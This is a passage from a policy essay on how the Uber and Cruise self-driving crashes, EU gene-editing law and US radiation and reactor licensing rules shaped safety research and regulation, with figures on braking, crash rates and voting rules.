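| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

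The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and that braking could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

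The published speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of these choices. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was about 50 metres away when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, so it could have stopped in time if the software had correctly predicted her path at that moment. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast and removed the one-second delay. With those changes, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian's risk of death is about 10 percent at 23 mph and 50 percent at 42 mph.

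The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two radar systems interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash for the investigators. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

All this left Vasquez as the main protection, and she was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. In the autumn before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one so that it could run more cars. Managers rarely checked the video recorded of operators, although they had caught 18 breaking the phone policy in the previous year. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but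 no safety division or formal safety plan.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### How the industry and the regulators responded

Uber stopped road testing for nine months. When it resumed, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. It created a safety department separate from the development teams and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber also reran the Tempe crash in simulation and found that its new software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence that the software had improved in general, because the engineers knew which crash it had to avoid.

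A few companies, including Toyota and Nvidia, paused their own road tests. But in October 2018, seven months after Herzberg's death, California gave Waymo, Google's sister company, the state's first permit to test cars with nobody inside.

The NTSB wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require a safety report from every company testing on public roads and to evaluate the reports. These reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. NHTSA did not make the reports compulsory. Pennsylvania wrote new guidance that drew heavily on the Tempe crash, but Arizona still had no application process for testing by the time of the NTSB's report. With so little required of them, the companies largely decided for themselves what lessons to draw.

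### Safety cases

The safety case gained more from the crash than any other method. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that would together make it true, each of which needs evidence.

Koopman (2019), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who worked on the problem with Beth Osyk, argues that a human supervisor makes road tests safe only if three things are true. The supervisor must be alert enough to respond in time, must handle the failure well, and must face only the kinds of failure that a human can catch. A company could check alertness with video of the supervisor's eyes, and handling with surprise faults on a closed track. It could learn what kinds of failure to expect from a log of the software's past mistakes. Uber could have checked alertness at any time, since it already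 had the cameras.

The argument matters as much as the evidence because the smaller claims affect one another. In an invented example, a test car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. The supervisor is looking away 2 percent of the time and fails to correct 1 percent of the mistakes they do see. About 3 percent of mistakes get through (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), or one every 34,000 miles. The engineers then improve the software so that it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor gets bored and looks away 30 percent of the time. Now about 31 percent of mistakes get through, or one every 33,000 miles, so the test is no safer even though the software is ten times better. Koopman and Osyk therefore argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that a safety case should consider the software's failures and the supervisor's effectiveness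 together.

Uber published a safety case framework in July 2019 and let anyone reuse it. Its top claim was that the company's cars were "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". According to Quartz, an Uber executive told a symposium on automated vehicles that the company had to earn back trust. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, objected that Uber had published goals without evidence. In an email headed *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (2019), he asked how safe is safe enough, and what evidence would show that a system had reached that level. The objection was correct, because a framework shows outsiders only the questions a company intends to ask itself, and they also need the answers. It also applies to most of what other companies have published since.

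### UL 4600 and the test-driver rules

The crash also influenced UL 4600, the first American standard written for fully autonomous vehicles. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard grew out of a talk that Michael Wagner, head of the consultancy Edge Case Research, gave five weeks after Herzberg's death. The standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published it in April 2020, after a panel of 31 experts approved it. The panel included members from Uber and other companies, an insurer, universities, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation.

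UL 4600 specifies what a safety case must cover, with long lists of hazards to consider, such as black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. It does not set a maximum crash rate or require particular sensors. An independent assessor must review the safety case, but the assessor may be a company employee. There is no certificate, and the company need not announce that it complies, so the standard can improve a company's work without the public learning anything about it.

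UL 4600 also addressed a different problem from the one in Tempe, where Uber's failure was in testing. While the standard was still in draft, the NTSB noted that it was for finished products and would not give comprehensive guidance on testing. Safety cases were already common in aviation, rail and nuclear power, and Edge Case Research had the expertise before the crash. As with risk assessment after Three Mile Island, the accident probably led to earlier adoption of a method that specialists already favoured. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes safety cases as best practice since UL 4600. Wagner and Carlan work for the firm that helped to write the standard, but Waymo (2023) and the trucking company Aurora also adopted the approach.

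Carmakers dealt with the testing problem more directly. Toyota, GM and Ford were among the members of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), formed in April 2019, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019). AVSC's first guidance (2019) was on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. AVSC recommended at least two people in the car during early testing, and warned that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. SAE International (2020), the engineering society, incorporated the guidance into its recommended practice for road tests. All of this was voluntary, and AVSC mainly publishes advice, whereas the nuclear industry's INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants.

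Uber sold its self-driving unit before finishing the reforms. In May 2019 it had told investigators that a full safety management system would take four to five years. The December 2020 sale to Aurora valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before (Silicon Republic, *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies*, 2020). Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash was one of several reasons for the sale. Investors worried about the cost and the long wait for a return (Fortune, 2020), and the pandemic had cut Uber's income.

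The safety work continued after Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora because the people doing it moved too. Nat Beuse, who had led safety at Uber's unit, took the same job at Aurora. Aurora required a completed safety case before launching driverless trucks in Texas, and the trucks began carrying freight without a driver in 2025.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the light, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

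Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told regulators, and filed the resulting report with the state (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video without explaining it. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Senior staff were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision.

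Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day, but its written report left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel's report concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) was sceptical of that report's scope, pointing out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The terms included a $500,000 fine and a safety compliance programme with annual reports for three years (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

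California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later. It never resumed driverless rides for the public. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, stopped funding it in December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement.

Concealing the dragging probably did Cruise more damage than the crash. Another driver had caused the first impact, and California acted only after it learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Uber's car had killed somebody, yet the company was testing again in nine months, though at low speed and with a person at the wheel. Still, the dragging was itself a serious fault. It led Cruise to recall 950 cars, and California also declared the cars unsafe in its order. Even if Cruise had been candid,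 it might have lost its permits for a few months. GM's decision to give up was less closely connected to the concealment. GM cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, which would have been a problem anyway.

Research into what a car should do just after a collision also clearly fit existing plans. NHTSA's 2017 guidance had listed post-crash behaviour among its 12 safety topics but let companies decide how much attention to give it.

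### What happened to Cruise's staff and data

Cruise dismissed nine executives in December 2023 and laid off about 900 people, a quarter of its workforce. The cuts hindered the inquiry into the crash, because Quinn Emanuel could not interview several people who had been at the scene or had monitored the car remotely. Some of them refused to talk after losing their jobs. In February 2024 Cruise appointed its first chief safety officer, who left a year later when GM cut about half of the remaining staff and moved most of the others to its own driver-assistance projects.

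GM kept the data from Cruise's five million driverless miles. In October 2025 it announced that it would use models trained on that data in a car, due in 2028, that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. But outside researchers can't use the data to study why Cruise's cars failed.

Cruise had already published one useful study. With researchers from the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, it used 5.6 million miles of driving to measure how often human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco crash. They found one crash every 15,414 miles, including minor ones that nobody reports to the police. Cruise no longer has any cars to compare with that rate, but anyone else can still use it as a benchmark.

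### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or more advanced driver assistance. Companies had to report serious crashes within 24 hours (Inside Global Tech, 2021). The order created the first national list of such crashes that did not depend on which ones companies chose to publicise.

But comparing companies' safety requires mileage as well as crash counts. Suppose one company's vehicles have 30 injury crashes in 60 million miles and another's have 10 in 5 million. The first company has more crashes but a lower rate, 0.5 per million miles compared with 2. The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so researchers must get it from the companies or from state regulators. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash, sometimes with different details.

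Companies can keep some of the most useful information secret. According to Buchalter (2023), they may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written description of the crash. Tesla withheld the descriptions of its first robotaxi crashes in 2025, so outsiders could count the crashes but not tell what had gone wrong.

In April 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order, effective 16 June. The deadline for reporting serious crashes rose from one day to five, and companies no longer have to report minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of property damage. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that NHTSA kept the order's basic structure despite speculation that it would repeal the order. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes NHTSA's chief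 counsel as wanting companies to "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process".

The longer reporting deadline may not do much harm, since Cruise's account was still incomplete after ten days and faster reporting would not have fixed that. The damage threshold matters more to researchers, because a fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new rule rather than better driving. The threshold affects comparisons of injury crashes much less.

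### Waymo's crash comparison

The most substantial use of this data is a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The crash data came from the federal reports and the mileage from Waymo. As a benchmark, the team used police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, on similar roads and in similar vehicles, and adjusted for unreported injuries. They counted every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault.

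| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39–99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, any injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, airbag deployed | 91% | 76–98% |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo's cars were in only two such crashes, while the benchmark implied about 13. Two more crashes would have lowered the estimated reduction from 85 to about 69 percent. Even the bottom of the interval is a large improvement.

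The study covered too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have fewer than one over the distance studied. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

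It is reasonable to be wary of Waymo's study of its own product, because the company chose the benchmark and the adjustment for unreported injuries and supplied the mileage. But it could not easily hide an injury crash from a federal list that the police and others can check. Anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis with a different benchmark.

The choice of benchmark is more open to criticism. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, addressed part of this. It found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than those in recent models. Driverless cars also travel empty between rides, so fewer people are inside to be injured. None of these objections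 seems large enough to eliminate the difference, but together they could make it noticeably smaller.

### Recalls and investigations since 2025

A fleet with a good average safety record can still have a specific dangerous fault. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Such a recall is usually a software update sent to the whole fleet, and Waymo had already installed this one.

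School buses were a more serious problem. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and stop sign out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 similar violations, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the fault. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. That month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

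The Austin cases show that crash statistics miss dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Passing a school bus causes a crash only if a child is in the way, so these cases would not have appeared in the federal reports. The evidence came from cameras on the district's buses, which Waymo did not control. Social media researchers have few such independent sources of evidence.

Other companies also issued recalls. Amazon's Zoox recalled 332 robotaxis in December 2025 because they could cross the centre line near intersections. None of these episodes produced a backlash comparable to the one against Cruise, and the companies kept operating.

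### How much came from commercial need

The crashes redirected safety research, but they probably changed its methods and timing more than its amount. After the Tempe crash, companies paid more attention to how humans supervise automation and put more of their reasoning into safety cases. After the Cruise crash, it was clear that a misleading report to a regulator could threaten a company's whole business. Research was cut back mainly at Cruise, which lost its staff and driverless cars.

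Much of this work would have been necessary without either crash. A company that wants to remove the driver has to convince its own managers, insurers and customers that the car can drive without one. Waymo published its safety framework in October 2020, the same month it opened its fully driverless service in Phoenix to the public. That timing suggests Waymo was following a commercial timetable more than responding to a crash two and a half years earlier. Uber now offers rides in other companies' autonomous cars and has published *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) for those companies.

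A safety case that can delay a launch counts as safety research, even if the company also needs it to sell rides. But a company has little commercial reason to publish the parts of its safety case that failed, or to pay for studies of hazards its customers never ask about. Companies had much less reason to volunteer the evidence that came from the federal reporting order and the cameras on Austin's buses.

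## How rules written during a backlash become hard to change

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order less than four years after issuing it. The EU took 25 years to loosen its 2001 law on GMOs, and then only for some plants and without changing the legal definition of a GMO. Part of the difference is that an agency can amend its own order, while an EU law needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the national governments. Rules also become harder to change as people get used to them.

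A *regulatory freeze* is a rule or legal definition set during a backlash that stays in force after the knowledge behind it has changed. The rule usually specifies which products it covers and who has to prove what before selling them. Its drafters have the products of the day in mind, so whether it covers a later invention depends on wording written before that invention existed.

Firms, regulators and campaigners then adapt to the rule. Large companies hire staff to prepare the required studies, which smaller rivals often can't afford. Regulators equip laboratories to check compliance. Organic farmers and "GM-free" brands build businesses that depend on the rule, and campaigners learn to enforce it in court. Many of them would therefore lose something if the rule were changed to reflect new knowledge.

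Finally, the rule stays in place unless a majority agrees on how to change it. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 members, 40 want a stricter rule, 35 want a looser one and 25 like it as it is. A proposal to loosen it gets 35 votes, because the members who want a stricter rule prefer the present one to a looser one. A proposal to tighten it gets 40. Both fail, although 75 members want to change the rule.

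Many old rules that have nothing to do with a backlash are just as hard to change as those written during one. A backlash can add a new rule, or it can make an existing rule too risky for politicians to change. Critics of regulation often confuse these two effects and blame public fear for rules that officials wrote years before the public was afraid.

### The European definition of a GMO

The EU's first directive on releasing GMOs dates from 1990, six years before European opinion turned. It defined a GMO by how it was made, as an organism whose genetic material had been changed in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. The EU kept that definition in the directive it adopted in March 2001, during the moratorium on new approvals, but added duties that came out of the backlash, such as monitoring crops after sale and limiting each approval to ten years.

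Taken literally, the definition covers many ordinary crops. Since the first half of the twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and kept the plants with useful mutations. This method, called mutagenesis, has produced more than 3,000 crop varieties. Plants bred this way were legally GMOs, but the directives exempted them from the rules because, according to the preamble, the exempt techniques had a long safety record.

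Gene editing made the wording matter. CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, lets a breeder cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place. The cell then repairs the cut, often leaving a small mutation. Radiation can produce the same mutation, along with many unwanted ones. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups asked a French court to rule that the exemption didn't cover newer kinds of mutagenesis, and the court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

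The Court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, thought the exemption could cover the newer methods. On 25 July 2018 the Court disagreed, holding that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record, which left out those that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. A breeder could therefore sell a plant freely if its mutation came from radiation, but needed a full GMO authorisation if the identical mutation came from CRISPR.

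The judgment was a reasonable reading of the text, though scientists criticised it heavily. The preamble tied the exemption to experience, and nobody had experience with a technique that didn't exist in 2001. The directive was more at fault, because it set a test that every new technique would fail at first and gave no procedure for passing it later. The Commission could update several of the directive's technical annexes without a new law, but not the list of exempt techniques.

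### The law of June 2026

National governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019. The study, published in 2021, concluded that the GMO rules were unfit for some of the newer techniques. The Commission proposed a law in July 2023, and Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026. The law covers plants made by editing their existing DNA or by adding genes from species that could cross with them through conventional breeding. Crops with genes from unrelated species, such as Bt maize, stay under the old rules.

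The preamble to the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), distinguishes two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could also arise naturally or by conventional breeding | All other plants covered by the law |
| Before sale | An authority verifies that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation under the GMO rules |
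| Labelling | Seed only | As for other GMOs |
| Weedkiller-tolerant plants, and plants that make a known insecticide | Excluded | Included |

The criteria for category 1 limit the size and number of changes to a plant's DNA. According to Meunier's *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (2026), a plant may have up to 40 modifications if it is soya, 80 if it is a potato and 120 if it is wheat. That is 20 for each copy of the genome, since soya has two copies, potatoes four and bread wheat six. The limit measures how closely a plant resembles conventional plants rather than how dangerous it is, since one modification can make a plant poisonous and a hundred may do nothing.

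The new law's exclusion of weedkiller-tolerant plants has a similar weakness. The stated reason is that careless use of such crops breeds resistant weeds and increases spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations had also found that the effect on wildlife came from how farmers sprayed. But a tolerant plant produced by conventional breeding or radiation still needs no GMO authorisation, so the law continues to regulate this hazard by technique.

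Opponents object to more than the criteria. Meunier, writing for Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GMOs, complains that companies can sell category 1 plants without a risk assessment, a detection method or monitoring after sale, and that no member state can ban them. Opponents also object to patents, because the law lets companies patent these plants and relies mostly on voluntary commitments to license them fairly. Meunier also says that a company obtains category 1 status simply by declaring it. That seems overstated, since the law requires an authority to verify the criteria first, although the authority checks the plant's DNA and not its effects.

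The complaint about detection is harder to judge. European GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish two plants with identical DNA, so companies could not have met the old requirement for some plants. But an edited plant with 40 particular changes may be quite easy to recognise if the company has to publish them.

The voting rules also helped the new law in the end. By the second reading in the EU Parliament, the governments had agreed their text, and opponents needed a majority to stop it. Parliament can amend a text at that stage only with an absolute majority of its 720 members, or 361 votes. Meunier counted 663 members present, so an amendment needed votes from about 54 percent of them. Some amendments to restore risk assessment or labelling failed narrowly.

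The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and edited plants remain under the GMO rules until then. It came 25 years after the 2001 directive and 36 years after the 1990 definition, and both gaps are two years longer if counted to the date the law applies. At first, though, there was little the definition could misclassify. Counted from the description of CRISPR in 2012, the delay was 14 years, or 16 if counted to 2028.

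Legal challenges may make rules written during a backlash last longer. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* describes two cases against the EU's new GMO rules, one from the Slovak government and one from a group led by an organic plant-breeding association. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* describes a lawsuit by businesses that want to stay GMO-free, including seed breeders, farmers, food processors and traders. These businesses had adapted to the old rules and have commercial as well as environmental reasons to defend them.

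Even if the law survives, much of the old system will remain. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route. The EU got its majority by making an exception for plants that resemble familiar ones and keeping the existing rules for everything else.

### Radiation and the linear model

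American radiation rules are a popular but weaker example of fear written into law. They rest on the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

The NRC's recent proposal to let nuclear sites release somewhat more radioactive material shows how the model works. Doses are measured in rem, and an American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. A common estimate is that each rem adds 5 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. If 10,000 people each receive 0.01 rem a year from a nearby plant for 70 years, each accumulates 0.7 rem, and the model predicts 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 extra deaths among them. At 0.025 rem a year, each accumulates 1.75 rem, and the model predicts 8.75 deaths. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives the agency's figures for this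 change as 0.04 and 0.09 deaths per 100 people, which match these results after rounding.

Nobody could check this by counting deaths in the town. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so the town would expect 2,000 such deaths anyway, and chance would often move that number by 40 in either direction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 8.75 extra deaths per 10,000, researchers would need to follow about 3.3 million exposed people and as many unexposed ones (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.000875²) until they all died. If a harmless dose exists and is higher than the town's, the true number of extra deaths is zero, which would also be hard to show by counting deaths.

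The model is therefore partly a decision about how to act without direct evidence. The NRC admitted this in 1991, when it called the linear model appropriate as a matter of policy because nobody had convincing evidence of a threshold. Later evidence has slightly strengthened the case for the model. Two large ongoing studies of radiation workers have so far found a roughly linear relation between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis in which the threshold, if there is one, was no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit of 5 rem for workers.

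### "As low as reasonably achievable"

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, staying under the legal limit isn't enough. American rules therefore also require companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle called ALARA. It entered the rules in 1971, eight years before Three Mile Island, but the backlash had already begun. Local opposition to reactors was growing, and two scientists at a government laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, were publicly arguing that the permitted doses could kill thousands of people a year.

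How strict it is to require doses "as low as reasonably achievable" depends on how "reasonably" is defined. One way to define it is to set a price per unit of dose avoided. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example. At that price, a shield that saves 20 workers 0.1 rem each, or 2 person-rem in total, is worth buying for up to $10,400. Assuming 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, $5,200 per person-rem equals $10.4 million per death avoided. The NRC says that companies generally spend well above its figure, and that inspectors and managers have come to expect any available reduction, whatever it costs.

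For two decades, attempts to change the radiation rules failed in both directions. From 2002, the NRC's staff worked on bringing the rules closer to newer international recommendations. They proposed developing a lower limit for workers, but the commissioners rejected this in 2012. Most commenters on a 2014 outline of other changes doubted that the benefits justified the cost, and the agency dropped the project in 2016. Three petitions in 2015 asked the agency to abandon the linear model and ALARA and to raise the limits, and it denied them in 2021. It's hard to say whether the rules that remained were too strict or too lenient.

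In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, claiming they lacked a sound scientific basis. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the model. It could find no alternative with enough scientific support, and it also rejected the idea of treating all doses below some limit as harmless. The limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public would remain, with some room for exceptions. Below those limits, companies would have to take specific steps at set doses, such as training workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and individually monitoring those who may receive more than 0.5 rem.

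Public comment on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, a few days after NPR published *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the agency expected to finish the rule in the coming months. The Department of Energy, which has its own reactors, had already stopped using ALARA without a public rulemaking.

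There is a good case that the old rules were sound. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that if risk is proportional to dose, dropping ALARA can only let exposure rise. The NRC replies that existing limits are protective and that companies may keep their present programmes. But companies would no longer be required to keep them. The expected savings are also small, at $9.5 million a year for the whole industry and about $1 million for regulators. Amir Bahadori, a radiation specialist at Kansas State University who thinks ALARA has been widely misinterpreted, told Nuclear News that workers could cancel the savings by demanding higher pay if their doses rose even slightly. Bahadori added that the very low limits on releases make it easy for plants to rebut claims that they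 are harming their neighbours.

That last advantage matters to an industry with a history of public distrust. The linear model is not a regulatory freeze, because the knowledge behind it hasn't been overturned. ALARA is closer to one, but critics object to its cost and enforcement, problems the NRC could perhaps have fixed by making its price per person-rem binding.

### Licensing rules for one kind of reactor

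The rules for licensing reactors had fallen further behind the technology. The NRC wrote them mainly for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core, because American companies were ordering that type. Many of the rules concern problems specific to that design, such as a burst pipe letting high-pressure water escape. In some newer designs the fuel is dissolved in molten salt at low pressure, so a rule about emergency water pumps makes little sense. The developer had to request and justify an exemption from each such rule.

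The backlash created neither this mismatch nor the delays in licensing. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of attempts to reform the NRC (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The Three Mile Island accident led to more rules and moved the agency's attention from new reactors to existing ones. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first unit got its operating licence six years after its construction permit. The second, under construction at the time of the accident, took 13 years, though rising costs and weak demand were delaying many plants by then.

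With no orders for new reactors, nobody was pressing for different rules either. Congress finally ordered a new licensing route in 2019, when several companies were developing unconventional designs. The NRC completed the route, called Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year before its deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). It took effect on 29 April. Part 53 works for any type of reactor, and developers can use risk analysis to show which safety requirements their design needs. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

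Part 53 is optional, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* notes. Like the EU's new category of plants, it adds an alternative to the old rules instead of replacing them, which avoids a fight with companies that have spent decades learning the old system. The NRC went further in July 2026 and proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation.

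Longstreth and colleagues support reform but warn that making so many sweeping changes at once could damage public confidence in the regulator and bring back the political fights that slowed nuclear power before. They represent a group that promotes energy innovation, so they have no obvious interest in keeping old rules. An accident at a reactor licensed under the new rules would probably make those rules very hard to defend, even if the rules had little or nothing to do with its cause.

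### Drivers and thirteen-year-olds

American vehicle safety standards, first issued in 1967, were written for human drivers. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it was willing to treat a self-driving system as the "driver" for some purposes. But the brake standard required a foot control, and Google wanted a car without pedals. NHTSA could not remove that requirement through interpretation, so Google would need a new rule or an exemption.

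Exemptions from the rule were limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise that limit in stages to 100,000. A similar bill was already meeting objections in the Senate when Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, and it never came to a vote there. The crash probably helped the objectors, but disputes over lawsuits and consumer rights also held up the bill. The backlash may therefore have helped preserve a rule written half a century earlier. That rule did not protect people from crashes like this one, because Uber's car had the usual pedals and could be tested without an exemption.

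The American age limit for online data has an even weaker connection to a backlash. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Edward Markey, who worked on the law in the House, wanted a higher age but had to compromise. When opinion later turned against Facebook, which did not exist until 2004, many people wanted to extend the protection to older teenagers. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have done so, but the House didn't vote on it before the session ended, so the older rule survived a backlash that was pushing to change it.

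| Rule | Year | Did it come before the backlash? |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of a GMO | 1990 | Yes, by six years |
| EU monitoring duties and ten-year approvals | 2001 | No, the EU adopted them during it |
| ALARA | 1971 | Before Three Mile Island, but after local opposition had begun |
| Licensing rules for light-water reactors | Mostly 1950s to 1970s | Mostly, though the accident added to them |
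| Vehicle standards that assume a driver | From 1967 | Yes, by about 50 years |
| Age limit of 13 for online data | 1998 | Yes, by 20 years |

Only the EU's monitoring duties and approval limits clearly began in a backlash. Anyone who wants to keep rules from becoming hard to change therefore also has to look at those written when there was no backlash, especially rules that define a technology by its current form.

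### Which tests become worth paying for

Rules also influence research, because companies pay for the tests they need for approval and have less reason to pay for others. Under the EU's old system, a breeder with a gene-edited tomato had to follow a procedure designed for crops with foreign genes. The required studies could cost more than a small breeder could hope to earn from the tomato, whether or not they answered any real question about it. Many breeders would sensibly have dropped the project, leaving the plant's safety unstudied.

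From 2028 the same breeder will mainly need to show which parts of the DNA have changed. That makes sequencing worth paying for and leaves little commercial demand for studies of diet or wildlife. If edited crops have ecological effects that their DNA doesn't reveal, public funders will have to pay for the research to find them. The opponents' demand for detection methods makes most sense for this research, since researchers can't study a crop's effects if they don't know where it is growing.

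With radiation, ALARA made it worthwhile to develop better shielding, remote tools and ways of shortening work in radioactive areas. A company had little to gain from studying whether very small doses do any harm, because the answer would not have changed its legal duties. That left the question to governments. The US Department of Energy ran a research programme on low doses from the late 1990s but ended it in 2016, the year the NRC gave up updating its rules. The two decisions may be unrelated, but an agency has less use for new evidence when it isn't going to revise a rule, and less reason to revise the rule without new evidence.

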